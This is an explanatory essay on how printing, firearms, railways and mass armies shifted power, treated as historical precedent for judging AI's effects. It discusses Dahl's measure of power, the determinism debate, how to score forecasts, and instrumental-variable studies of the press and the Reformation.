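# Past technologies judged to centralize or spread power, as precedents for AI

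## What it means to say that a technology centralizes or spreads power

People have long held that some technologies centralize power by helping a few people command many, and that others spread it by helping the many act for themselves. Aristotle linked cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy, as Hariri and Wingender recount in *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (2025), a study of which states adopted which weapons since 1816. Later writers made similar claims about the printing press, the gun, the radio, the nuclear reactor and the computer, and writers today make them about artificial intelligence (AI).

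Some AI developers and funders want to speed up the capabilities that reduce risk, so that these arrive before the dangerous ones. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as write persuasive text or direct a drone, as distinct from who may use it. Speeding up the protective ones first is called differential technological development, and a common example is the seatbelt, which someone could have invented before the car. Anyone choosing among capabilities in this way will probably ask whether a given one concentrates power, but the same capability can both help concentrate power and help prevent it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very fast AI progress would bring, warns that AI surveillance could help an authoritarian government find dissenters, and adds that it could also expose a group plotting a coup.

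Past technologies are the usual evidence in such arguments. Allan Dafoe, who led frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that favoring one technology over another requires identifying two viable paths and then foreseeing where each leads, including the further technologies it will spawn. He thinks both steps are very hard. History is mainly evidence about the second. A funder might put some trust in predictions about AI if well-informed people in 1500 or 1925 could usually tell which way a new technology would push power, but should trust such predictions less if those people mostly could not.

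### Power, and where to measure it

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. A police officer who makes drivers turn when they meant to go straight has power over them. Someone who stands on a street corner and commands all drivers to keep to the right shows no such power, because they would have done so anyway.

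Dahl measured A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose a student has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor politely suggests reading it and the chance stays the same, M is zero. If the professor then threatens to fail the student and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

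A technology's effect on power is likewise how much a ruler, a firm or a crowd can influence other people with it, minus how much they could have influenced them without it. We can observe only the first of these in the historical record.

Dahl also doubted that anyone can add power up. A professor can make ten students turn up for a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half of the drivers who park near the professor's office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought there was no answer to which of them has more power, because no valid scale combines the number of people who comply, what they comply with and how reliably they do it. So anyone who claims that a technology "centralized power" has to specify whose power they mean, and over whom.

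It helps to separate four levels of power: between states, between a state and its people, within organizations or markets, and over what people believe. At a given level, a technology centralizes power if its spread leaves fewer actors able to make others comply, and decentralizes power if its spread leaves more actors able to act, resist or bargain.

A technology can spread power at one level while centralizing it at another. Suppose a company starts selling a cheap roadside camera that recognizes every passing vehicle. The camera spreads power among states, because small, poor states can now watch their borders about as well as rich ones. But it also centralizes power within each of those states, because the police can now follow any driver they like, including a protest organizer who used to travel unnoticed.

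Langdon Winner complained in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986) that people who argue about decentralization too seldom ask which centers they mean. Some observers had called the car an extremely decentralized form of transport. Winner thought this was true of owning and driving cars, but that making them and building roads were very different. He also found it absurd to call the oil industry decentralized because Exxon controlled only about a tenth of the American petroleum market, since most of its rivals were also huge. He would probably have accepted the word for Chinese restaurants in Portland, Oregon, if none had more than a tenth of the trade and they did not all belong to one person.

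Power over belief is the hardest of the four to observe, because a listener persuaded by a broadcaster does not resist and looks the same from outside as one who already agreed. Dahl's definition still covers this case, but detecting the power requires comparing what the listener thinks with what they would otherwise have thought.

### How much the technology decides

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties largely fix its social effects. People often confuse it with the claim that the technologies themselves were bound to arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong form of this second claim in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the valley floor. Their evidence is largely about simultaneous invention. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the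 same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876.

Even if all of that is true, the question about power stays open. Two patent filings for the telephone on the same day suggest that somebody was going to invent it around then, but they don't show whether one national company or a thousand local cooperatives would run the lines. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, rejects even the claim that a technology's arrival is inevitable, and argues that people can still choose which technologies to advance first.

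The opposing view holds that institutions decide the effect. Dafoe described its rise in the 80,000 Hours interview. Writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had treated technology as a force with a direction of its own. A later generation of sociologists studied closely how particular inventions came about, and found people with interests and ideas, many dead ends, and nothing that made the bicycle's final shape inevitable. "Determinism" became a term of criticism. FPRI's essay *War and Technology* (2009) argues a milder version, that whether a technology does good or ill depends on what humans choose to do with it. The weakness of this approach, as Winner objected in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1986), is that taken literally it suggests that technical things do not matter at all.

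A view between these two is that a technology makes some actions cheaper and others more expensive, which changes who can afford to do what. This makes some distributions of power more likely without guaranteeing any of them. The blog post *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later* (2010) quotes a list of centralizing tendencies from Winner, one of which is that new devices tend to raise the size at which an organization works most efficiently. If large organizations become cheaper to run than small ones, we should expect more large ones, though a law or an entrenched local custom can hold them back.

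Dafoe argues that technology creates new options, and that military and economic competition pushes people to take them. Groups may decline a new technology, but if a rival gains an advantage from it, they must eventually adopt it or lose ground. Dafoe takes an example from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain kept local power stations under local control, which suited British ideas of democracy, until around the Second World War, when the extra cost became too much and the country moved toward a national grid.

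Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. In Dafoe's telling, the regime gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, and the country let the technology lapse for roughly two centuries. Then Commodore Perry's American steamships arrived in 1853, and within about 15 years a revolution had set Japan on the path to modern industry and arms. Dafoe chose the case because it is unusually clear-cut, and being an island helped Japan hold out. It also supports the institutional side more than it may seem to, since a political decision about firearms held for generations. Both sides could therefore be right, the institutional one about the next 20 years and the technological one about the next 300.

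The dispute over whether technology or human choice drives these changes may persist partly because scholars study different spans of time. Dafoe notes that those who study events close up tend to find human choice, while those who study centuries tend to find technology at work. Daniel Chandler, in *Technological or Media Determinism*, a survey of the debate, judges rigorous proof "difficult if not impossible." The view that technology shifts power by making some actions easier or cheaper at least gives people something to check. They can identify which action changed, and for whom, and then look at whether those people gained power.

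### Scoring a forecast

A forecast about power is scorable if its author made it before the outcome and stated a direction, a level of power and a rough date. The marks are these:

- **Right:** power moved in the stated direction, at the stated level, at about the stated time.
- **Wrong:** power moved the other way, or hardly moved.
- **Mixed:** the forecast held only in part, for instance at one of two stated levels, or decades late.
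- **Too vague to score:** the direction, the level or the date is missing.

A forecast of how a technology will affect power needs a date, because without one the forecaster can always say the effect is still to come. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, cites "Amara's law", the observation that people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the long term.

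Under this rule, a 1924 forecast about electricity is too vague to score as right or wrong. Joseph Hart, a professor of education, wrote that steam had centralized everything for a century and that electricity would reverse this. "Electricity is a decentralizing form of power," Hart wrote, because lines carry it to every small need. Winner treats the forecast as a plain failure, because utilities generated and controlled electricity centrally and became far more powerful than the firms of the steam age. That looks fair at the level of markets, but Hart never named a level. A defender could say that Hart meant the users of electricity, since a small workshop could now run a machine without owning an engine. Hart also gave no date, beyond saying that a new stage was coming on.

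It is hard to be this strict because of hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. In *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian* (1974), Lynn White asked what a sensible adviser would have said in 1326, when gunpowder artillery appeared at Florence. The early guns were expensive, slow to load and rarely able to hit the same spot on a wall twice. The trebuchet, a stone thrower driven by a counterweight, could hit the same spot repeatedly. White argued that for the next hundred years the rational advice was to stick to the trebuchet. Yet armies had practically discarded it by the end of the century, probably because cannon made an impressive noise and conferred status. A reader who knows that cannon won will easily mistake some loose remark from the 1330s about fire and thunder for foresight.

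Survival bias arises because people remember the forecasts that were strikingly right or absurdly wrong and forget the rest. Hart's forecast is an example, since Winner quoted it to mock the hope that a new gadget will set people free. Winner also says that such hopes have greeted virtually every important new technological system for a century and a half. If that is even roughly true, writers have predicted liberation so often that some would have been right by luck, and one famous success is weak evidence of skill.

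### Separating the technology from everything else

Scoring a forecast also requires knowing what the technology did, and that requires Dahl's missing number, what would have happened without the technology. White illustrates the problem with eyeglasses, which were invented in the area of Lucca and Pisa in the 1280s. Glasses let aging clerks, lawyers and bankers go on reading, and so keep their posts, which should have slowed the promotion of younger men. But death rates seem to have risen in the early fourteenth century, even before the Black Death, and posts fell vacant faster. A historian who simply compared careers before and after would wrongly conclude that eyeglasses had sped up promotion.

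A natural experiment is a study that uses near-accidental differences in who received a technology to estimate its effect. If a flood had destroyed the glasses bound for some towns but not others, disease would still have struck both groups of towns about equally, so a lasting gap in promotions between them would probably be due to the glasses. The accident is essential because if richer towns had bought glasses first, the comparison would also pick up the effects of wealth.

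Accidents that clean are rare, so researchers often look for an instrumental variable, a factor that changes access to the technology and that they assume affects the outcome in no other way. Distance from Pisa might be one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of older clerks in nearby towns own glasses, compared with 10 percent in distant towns, and that young clerks in the nearby towns wait one year longer for promotion. Dividing the one-year delay by the 20-percentage-point difference in ownership (1 ÷ 0.2) suggests that going from no older clerks with glasses to all of them would add five years to the wait, if the effect grows in proportion to ownership.

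The estimate is valid only if distance from Pisa affected promotions solely through access to glasses. If towns near Pisa also had more trade, and trade created more posts, then distance also affected promotions through trade, and the answer of five years is wrong. Researchers can test for some of these other routes, but they can't rule out all of them from the data alone, so they also have to argue from what they know of the period. The estimate also describes only people whose access to glasses depended on distance, which excludes a rich banker who would have sent for them from anywhere.

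Both methods need many places or people that got the technology and many that did not, so they suit questions about what townspeople believed or how they treated their rulers. They work less well for power between states, because there are few great powers to compare and each one reacts to what its rivals adopt. A state without the technology therefore does not show what would have happened if nobody had it.

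## Printing, from the 1450s to the 1700s

A scribe who copies a book ten times does ten times the work. Around 1450 Johann Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, avoided this repeated work by printing with movable type. The printer casts each letter as a small metal block, sets the blocks in rows to make a page, inks them and presses paper against them. Afterwards the printer takes the page apart and reuses the blocks for another. Setting a page is slow, but each extra copy then needs little more than paper, ink and a pull on the press.

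Books became much cheaper. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, gives a fall of around 85 percent, due partly to better paper and ink. By 1500 printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had in the previous thousand years.

Printing did not make publishing easy for everyone. A scribe needed a pen and a desk, but a printer needed type, a press, a stock of paper and enough money to wait for sales. Printers also had to know how to cast type, a method that Gutenberg and his assistants guarded. They had the trade to themselves for about a decade, and the earliest known published instructions date from 1540. Authors could now reach thousands of readers, but they had to use a printer's workshop, which the authorities could find.

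It therefore mattered a great deal who ruled the towns with workshops. By 1500, 60 of the 100 largest European cities had a press. Books were heavy and damp spoiled them, so moving them was expensive. Dittmar reports that sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as 30 days' wages for a skilled craftsman. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a pamphlet from Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually set the type again and print it there. Anyone who wanted to suppress the pamphlet had to stop printers in every town that might reprint it. In the German lands those towns answered to many different rulers, whereas in England most presses were in London.

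### What contemporaries expected

The Church at first saw printing as useful. Rubin notes that it was one of the biggest early customers, and it ordered papal decrees, popular religious works, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates that remitted punishment for sins. Monasteries invited printers in. In the mid-1480s Berthold von Henneberg, the archbishop of Mainz, called printing a divine art, but he also banned the printing of German translations without approval from university scholars. He apparently expected printing to serve the Church as long as the Church chose the texts.

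Kings had similar hopes. Henry VIII of England authorized a large printed Bible in English in 1539, and its title page shows him handing out copies while the crowd below cries "Vivat Rex" ("Long live the king").

The most famous warning about the press supposedly came from a vicar of Croydon, near London. He is said to have warned, in a sermon under Henry VIII at Paul's Cross, an open-air pulpit in London, that the Pope must abolish knowledge and printing or printing would root him out. Jerusalem Demsas repeats the story in *Are you there Grok?*, an essay about AI in The Argument, and credits it to John Foxe, the English clergyman who wrote a major Protestant history of martyrs.

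The sentence does appear in Foxe's *Acts and Monuments*, but in the chapter on the invention of printing Foxe gives it as his own opinion and doesn't mention a vicar. Bible Truth Publishers' *Preaching at St. Paul's Cross* has a different version, in which the vicar "is said" to have preached, "We must root out printing, or printing will root out us." That piece is fiercely anti-Catholic and relies on a nineteenth-century book about printing. Foxe's book is enormous and he revised it several times, so he may have told the vicar's story elsewhere in it.

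Rowland Philipps, vicar of Croydon from 1497 to 1538, could have been the vicar who gave the warning. Morgan (2023), in *Tudor vicar who stood with Thomas More against Henry VIII*, says he preached before the king and sided with Rome over the royal divorce, but mentions no sermon on printing. If Philipps did give the warning, he did so by 1538 and had something to lose, so it would be better evidence of foresight than anything Foxe wrote.

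Foxe published the chapter in 1570, expanding earlier praise of printing and borrowing from a Lutheran tract. By then Martin Luther, whose attack on the Church in 1517 began the Protestant Reformation, had been dead for 24 years, and England had broken with Rome twice. Foxe invited the Pope to add up what Rome had lost since "the press began to preach", and wrote that people had already seen some of the damage and that more was likely to follow. So in most of the famous warning Foxe was explaining the past, and only the part about the Pope's final ruin is a forecast.

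Foxe argued that cheap books create more readers, who compare the Church's teaching with scripture and stop believing that the Pope is entitled to rule them. The Church had silenced the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus by burning him in 1415, but Foxe thought it could never silence the press in the same way. He wrote that Nicholas Belward had paid four marks and forty pence for a New Testament, and that the same money bought forty in Foxe's day. That is a price fall of 97.5 percent, far more than Dittmar or Rubin report. But Belward's copy was probably a forbidden English manuscript, and the seller would have charged for the risk.

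Foxe also reports a boast by William Tyndale, who translated the New Testament and had printed copies smuggled into England. Tyndale supposedly told a clergyman that before many years he would make a ploughboy know more scripture than the clergyman did. The boast includes something close to a date, which is rare. But according to *William Tyndale, John Foxe, and the "Boy That Driveth the Plough"*, it has no definitive source, and Foxe first printed it well after Tyndale's death in 1536.

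The clearest forecast came later and concerned the state. *Macaria*, a 1641 pamphlet that Hill quotes in *The printing explosion 1640-1660*, predicted that printing would spread knowledge until ordinary people understood their rights and refused to be ruled "by way of oppression." The pamphlet's date is certain, and it was written before the change it predicted had happened.

### Measuring what the press did

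Researchers can test Foxe's claim that printing spread Protestantism by checking whether, among hundreds of towns, those with a press by 1500 were more likely to turn Protestant later. But rich, literate, self-governing towns had more customers for printers and more readers for reformers, so they might have turned Protestant even if nobody had invented the press. A simple comparison would therefore credit the press with the effects of literacy.

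Rubin and Dittmar both tried to get around this by using each town's distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable, much as distance from Pisa might serve for eyeglasses. The reasoning has four steps:

1. At first only a few people in Mainz could print with movable type. Printing spread as they and their trainees moved away and opened shops, so towns closer to Mainz tended to get a press earlier.
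2. Mainz was not important enough otherwise for closeness to it to make a town Protestant or prosperous.
3. Distance can therefore predict each town's chance of having a press by 1500 without drawing on the town's own wealth or literacy.
4. If towns with a higher predicted chance turned Protestant more often, the press is the likely reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of nearby towns and 40 percent of distant towns had presses, and that nearby towns were 10 percentage points more likely to turn Protestant. Dividing 10 by 0.2, the difference in the share of towns with presses, implies that getting a press made a town 50 percentage points more likely to turn Protestant.

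Rubin's actual estimate is close to that. Having an early press, one set up by 1500, raised a town's chance of being Protestant in 1530 by 52.1 percentage points. The effect shrank to 43.6 points for 1560 and 28.7 points for 1600. Rubin's 2014 published version gives the last figure as at least 29 points. Someone in 1530 would therefore have judged the press nearly twice as influential as someone in 1600. Rubin suggests that early presses helped the Reformation arrive, while politics and the later spread of printing did more to decide where it lasted.

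Dittmar looked at growth instead, and found that cities that got presses in the 1400s grew 60 percent faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. Dittmar attributes this partly to commerce. From the 1480s, printers sold textbooks that taught readers how to calculate interest, convert currencies and divide profits. Ports with presses, where merchants could use these skills most, gained the most.

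City growth is only indirect evidence about power. A bigger town with richer merchants could probably bargain harder with its prince, but Dittmar did not measure bargaining. The comparison also can't show whether Europe as a whole gained, because cities then grew by attracting migrants, and printing cities may have attracted them from cities without a press. Dittmar notes that the economic historian Gregory Clark found no effect of printing on overall productivity.

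Towns also did not adopt the press at random. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns with public mechanical clocks were about 16 percentage points likelier to adopt it. Clockmakers and printers both needed fine metalworking, and many of both trained as smiths. The researchers used a town's past solar eclipses as an instrument for clocks, on the theory that eclipses had encouraged people to build astronomical devices, the forerunners of clocks. They then used distance from Mainz as an instrument for the press, and estimated that towns with presses were 29 points likelier to be Lutheran by 1530 and 67 points likelier to be Calvinist by 1600. The Lutheran figure is well below Rubin's 52.1 for the same year. Rubin had counted all Protestants, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the size of the effect depends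 a good deal on how it is measured.

### The trouble with distance

All of these estimates except Dittmar's 60 percent rely on distance from Mainz, and Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, argues that such distances mislead. Most of Zhao's tests concern distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught, which economists had also used to predict which places turned Protestant. Zhao collected the dates when 63 cities first printed Luther's work between 1517 and 1530, and found no sign that nearer cities printed it earlier. Many pamphlets were printed both within 400 kilometers of Wittenberg and farther away. In 83 percent of those cases, printers in both areas produced them in the same year, with an average gap of about a month.

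Distance from Wittenberg still predicts Protestantism in the statistics. But Zhao replaced Wittenberg with other cities and got similar results. In simulations, distance from a chosen point often looked significant even when the true spread had started somewhere else, from several places, or from nowhere in particular. This happens because neighboring towns share rulers, dialects, trade routes and crops, so the towns near almost any point on the map will differ from distant ones in some way.

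In the invented example, if shared regional politics caused 4 of the 10 points of difference between near and far towns, only 6 would be due to the press. The estimate would then fall from 50 points to 30.

Zhao applies the same argument to Mainz, but there are some replies to it. A peddler could carry Luther's ideas anywhere in a pamphlet, whereas typecasting spread only when a trained person moved, so distance could have held back presses without holding back pamphlets. Dittmar also found that distance from Mainz did not predict how fast cities grew before printing existed, as one would expect if distance affected growth only through the press.

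That check supports Dittmar's result more than Rubin's, which can't be tested the same way because there were no Protestants before Luther. Dittmar's estimate of 60 percent is also less vulnerable because it comes from comparing similar cities directly, with distance from Mainz as a second test. If the second test fails, a strong association remains, though it might partly reflect the skilled metalworkers who were already there. The press probably did help Protestantism spread. Luther's 30 publications sold over 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520, and earlier reformers reached far fewer people. But neither the figure of 52 points nor even the lower one of 29 is safe to rely on.

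### Licenses, monopolies and a common language

Rulers feared the press but also learned to use it. Banning it outright worked badly. Francis I of France banned all printing in January 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass, and backed down within weeks. Foxe advised the Pope to abolish printing, but even a powerful king could not do that in one country.

Controlling particular books was more practical. The chapter headings of Foxe's 1583 edition include an order by the bishop of London calling in English New Testaments, a list of other forbidden books, and royal injunctions against books in English. Rome issued its own Index of forbidden books in 1559.

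England then found a cheaper way to control printing by having printers police one another. In 1557 Mary I gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers. With few exceptions only its members could print, and in return the company searched for illegal presses and seized what they produced. Members had good reason to report illegal printers, who competed with them for business. Inspection was possible because mass copying was done in fixed workshops. The crown also sold or granted exclusive rights to particular books, and John Day, who printed Foxe, grew rich partly on such rights. From 1586 the government allowed presses only in London, apart from one each at Oxford and Cambridge.

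Before 1640 English newspapers were illegal. When royal control collapsed in the political crisis that led to civil war, printers quickly began publishing them. Hill counts 722 newspapers by 1645, though the count comes from a single collection and probably means issues, not titles. This growth probably seemed to support *Macaria*'s argument at the time, but Parliament brought back licensing in 1643 and the restored monarchy strengthened it in 1662. Licensing lasted, with one gap, until Parliament failed to renew the law in 1695, more than two centuries after printing had reached England.

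Printing also helped governments standardize law and language. A king could send the same text of a law to every county and expect officials to apply the same words. In 1539 Francis I ordered French courts to keep their records in French, which gave the language of the royal administration an advantage over Latin and the regional languages. The historian James Simpson, quoted in The Argument, argues that print allowed "a much tighter, centralized surveillance of written production" and helped a common standard for the language form faster. In England the standard was London English, and many local varieties disappeared from writing.

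The papacy centralized in the same way. In 1570, the year of Foxe's prophecy, Pope Pius V issued a single printed missal, the book of texts for the Mass, and required it everywhere except where a local rite was at least 200 years old. Enforcing identical wording across a continent would have been far harder with handwritten copies. Within the Catholic world, the press therefore probably strengthened the papacy, which Foxe had expected it to abolish.

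Unlike Rubin's and Dittmar's evidence, the evidence for these centralizing effects consists mainly of laws, institutions and plausible mechanisms. The effects are harder to measure because we can't easily compare hundreds of kingdoms that had presses with hundreds that didn't, but that doesn't mean they were smaller.

### Was it the press or the institutions around it?

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case that the technology itself caused change in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Each generation of hand copies added errors. Printing gave scholars in distant cities the same page, so they could compare it with other texts, report mistakes and expect a better edition. It also preserved knowledge, because a text printed in a thousand copies was rarely lost. Eisenstein thought these changes lay behind much of the Reformation and modern science, though she was careful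 not to call printing the only agent of change.

Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were not as reliable as this account requires. Printers pirated one another's work, changed texts and made many mistakes. Around 1550 John Bale, a Protestant writer and friend of Foxe, gave up printing references in his margins because hasty and greedy printers had moved them and altered their numbers, even though two learned correctors were at hand. Readers could not tell from the page alone whether it matched what the author had written. In Johns's view, people had to build trust in printed books through guild rules, licensing, the reputations of particular booksellers, and learned societies.

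The dispute bears on power because fast copying and reliable copying help different people. Rubin replies to Johns in a footnote that the speed of reproduction is what matters for the Reformation. That seems right for pamphlets. Printing errors would do little to weaken an attack on the Pope, and Luther could spread his before anyone had organized a response. But a statute, a star catalog or an official Bible is useless if nobody trusts the text. If Johns is right, guilds, churches and governments held the power to certify such texts, and they could use it to favor some publishers over others. The rebels' early advantage would then owe more to the press itself, while the authorities' later advantage would owe more to the institutions that people built around it.

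### Scoring the forecasts by level

Most of the predictions about printing lack a date, so they are hard to score.

| Forecast | Level of power | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vicar or Foxe: printing will root out the Pope | Over what people believe | Rome lost much of northern Europe, largely before Foxe wrote, and kept the south | Too vague: no date |
| Tyndale: a ploughboy will soon know more scripture than a clergyman | Over what people believe | Parliament barred laborers from reading the English Bible in 1543; the next king's government lifted the ban | Mixed, if Tyndale said it |
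| *Macaria*: people who know their rights will not bear oppression | Between a state and its people | Censorship collapsed in the 1640s, came back, and lapsed in 1695 | Too vague: no date |

A more generous judge could say that the vicar predicted the direction of change correctly. The Pope had lost his authority over England, Scotland, most of Scandinavia and much of Germany within 50 years of the sermon, if he preached it in the 1520s. Across Europe, the number of people who could found a church, publish a doctrine and keep followers clearly grew, so power over religious belief became less centralized.

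Within each territory, however, power often became more centralized, which none of these forecasters mentioned. Princes and town councils in Germany welcomed reformers partly because reform strengthened them against the Church, as Rubin notes, and some councilors wanted the Church's property. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let most German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their lands, and subjects who disagreed could move. For a Lutheran under a Catholic prince, or a Catholic under a Lutheran one, control over belief had passed from a distant authority to the local prince.

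Foxe documented the same shift in England, apparently without counting it against his theory. In his 1583 edition, a chapter on abolishing the Pope's authority in England leads directly into the act that made Henry VIII head of the English Church, with authority to correct "all errours, heresies, and abuses". Much further on, Foxe gives the penalties for denying Henry's own list of doctrines, and later still he tells the story of John Porter, whom he counts as a martyr for reading the Bible in St Paul's.

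It is hard to know how much of the rulers' gain came from printing. Henry's quarrel with Rome began over a divorce, and he might have taken over the Church without the press. But printing made it easier to give every parish the new oaths, injunctions and prayers in the same words.

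## Firearms, railways and mass armies, from the 1400s to today

A king who printed new religious rules still needed force against lords and towns that disobeyed them, and by the sixteenth century that force increasingly came from gunpowder. Writers have connected guns with political power in three ways, and an argument that mixes them can support almost any conclusion about guns. Cannon could break the castles of rebellious nobles, which helped kings. Muskets and rifles were cheap and easy to learn, which helped whoever could bring the most people to a fight. And rulers who needed very large armies sometimes had to grant rights to the people they recruited.

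### Cannon against castles

Lynn White thought a sensible adviser in 1326 would have recommended keeping the trebuchet for another hundred years. By the middle of the fifteenth century, guns had become the better choice. In 1449 and 1450 Charles VII of France retook Normandy from the English in about a year, and many garrisons surrendered once his guns arrived. Heavy guns needed foundries, powder, trained gunners and long teams of horses, so few lords below the king could afford many of them. A baron could no longer count on his stone walls to hold until the king's army ran out of food or money.

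Friedrich Engels, a German socialist and Karl Marx's closest collaborator, argued in *Anti-Dühring* (1877) that firearms were weapons of the towns, and of the kings they supported, against the nobility. He reasoned that making guns and powder took industry and money, which the townspeople had. Hariri and Wingender note that the historian William McNeill argued that artillery also strengthened the rulers of Safavid Persia and Japan.

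Artillery did not always favor the highest ruler, though. In the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, cannon helped princes against their own nobles but never let the emperor subdue the princes. Poland's kings also had cannon but still lost power to their nobles. From about 1500, Italian engineers began replacing tall stone walls with low, thick ramparts that could absorb cannon fire, so towns that had them could again hold out for months. These ramparts were very expensive, so they protected rich cities and states better than barons. Artillery probably centralized power within a territory where one ruler could already afford much more of it than anyone else.

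### Muskets, numbers and drill

A knight or a longbowman trained for years, but a recruit could learn to load and fire a musket in weeks. Adam Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that firearms brought the clumsy soldier closer to the skilled one than ever before, though not equal to him. If one person with a musket fights about as well as another, the larger force should usually win, which would favor ordinary people because they always outnumber their rulers.

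Smith, by contrast, expected a part-time militia to lose to a standing army. Soldiers in a modern battle stood in noise and smoke and might die at any moment from a shot they never saw coming, so order and obedience mattered most. They could learn these only by practicing together in large groups, and soldiers who did so every day learned them best. Muskets reduced the importance of personal skill and increased that of drill, which a government could pay for more easily than a crowd could.

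Almost anyone could use a musket, but Hariri and Wingender explain in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that muskets worked best when many soldiers fired together, so success required large armies. These armies needed officials to collect taxes, find recruits and manage supplies, which gave rulers a reason to build a bureaucracy.

The American War of Independence is the usual counterexample. In Engels's account, the British fought in rigid lines that could move only on level ground, while rebels used to hunting shot at them from the woods with rifles. Smith, writing as the war began, paid more attention to training. He thought the American militia might become a match for the British regulars if the war lasted through another campaign, because a militia that stays in the field long enough turns into a standing army. Smith's explanation fits the later years better, since the rebels built a drilled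 army and won the decisive siege at Yorktown in 1781 with the help of French regulars and a French fleet.

### Rights in return for service

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski made the best-known version of the bargaining argument in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio is the share of a society's population used for military purposes. He argued that a high ratio tends to reduce inequality, because rulers who depend on many people have to offer them something.

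Suppose a kingdom has 10 million people, living in households of five, and the king employs 100,000 professional soldiers, or 1 percent of the population. If no household sends more than one soldier, only 5 percent of households have someone in the army, and the king can replace anyone who complains. If a war then forces him to conscript a million people, the share rises to 10 percent of the population and half of all households. The king can't replace that many soldiers, so it becomes much harder to refuse their families the vote.

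Smith reported a common estimate that a modern European country could not keep more than one in a hundred of its people as soldiers without ruin. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, and finds that those at war in the eighteenth century had an average of 1.6 percent of their population under arms, so the estimate was already too low when Smith wrote. In 1794 France had 732,474 soldiers, or 2.7 percent of its roughly 27 million people. In the First World War it mobilized more than 15 percent.

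A ruler whose army is large relative to the population does not always have to bargain with his subjects. Sweden's army equaled 19 percent of its population in 1632, the highest figure in the dataset, but many of those soldiers were foreigners, whom the king could pay wages without owing his own subjects anything extra.

Political rights have sometimes followed military service. Britain, for example, introduced conscription in 1916 and gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918. But many rulers conscripted men long before granting them such rights. By Onorato and colleagues' dating, Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813, yet richer voters still had more weight in its state elections until 1918. Russia adopted universal conscription in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. The delay may partly be because a conscription law does not by itself produce a high ratio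 of soldiers to population. Most conscripts go home after a few years, and a government depends on a very large share of its people only during a major war.

Onorato and colleagues also found that democracies at war mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers did, after allowing for population, income and literacy. This result is consistent both with Andreski's bargain and with the possibility that people who already have the vote are more willing to fight.

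### Armies of millions

Onorato and colleagues argue that the railway mattered more to the rise of the mass army than the French Revolution, to which many scholars trace it. In 1793 the revolutionary government declared a *levée en masse*, a call-up of the whole nation. In those scholars' account, the idea that citizens fight for a country that belongs to them let states raise armies of a new size.

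Their reasoning starts with food. Before railways, a large army lived mostly off the land it crossed, so the harvest limited its size. Napoleon's armies moved fast partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place. Trains could bring food, ammunition and replacement soldiers from hundreds of miles away, and the telegraph let generals command forces too large to direct by messengers on horseback.

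To test this, Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each great power's armies across its own wars, using 443 country-years of war. They looked for jumps in 1789, when the French Revolution began, and in 1859, when France became the first country to make significant military use of railways, in a campaign in Italy. Average army size hardly changed after 1789, but after 1859 it was about two million soldiers higher, and the share of the population under arms was about two percentage points higher.

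Many other things changed around 1859, so they also measured railways directly. Each additional thousand kilometers of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or about 32,000 after they allowed for population, income, literacy, democracy and each country's own trend. When they included track in the comparison, most of the jump in 1859 disappeared, as we would expect if railways had caused it.

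Comparing Britain's army with its navy helps check the effect of railways, because navies don't rely on trains to reach battles. Between the war against Napoleon and the First World War, the navy grew by a little over 150 percent, while the army grew by 1,231 percent.

France did raise more soldiers after the Revolution. Its army in 1794 was twice as large as its previous peak in 1747, but the population had grown too, so the share under arms rose by only about 60 percent. By 1797 that share had fallen back to a normal eighteenth-century level. In 1918 the French army was 6.6 times larger than at Napoleon's peak. Onorato and colleagues still give nationalism some role. They use literacy as a rough stand-in for it, on the theory that schools taught loyalty to the nation, and find that literacy went with larger armies only where there were already many railways. One possible explanation is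 that people were willing to fight in huge numbers before states could feed armies that large. The journal version of *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014) reaches the same conclusions about railways and the Revolution.

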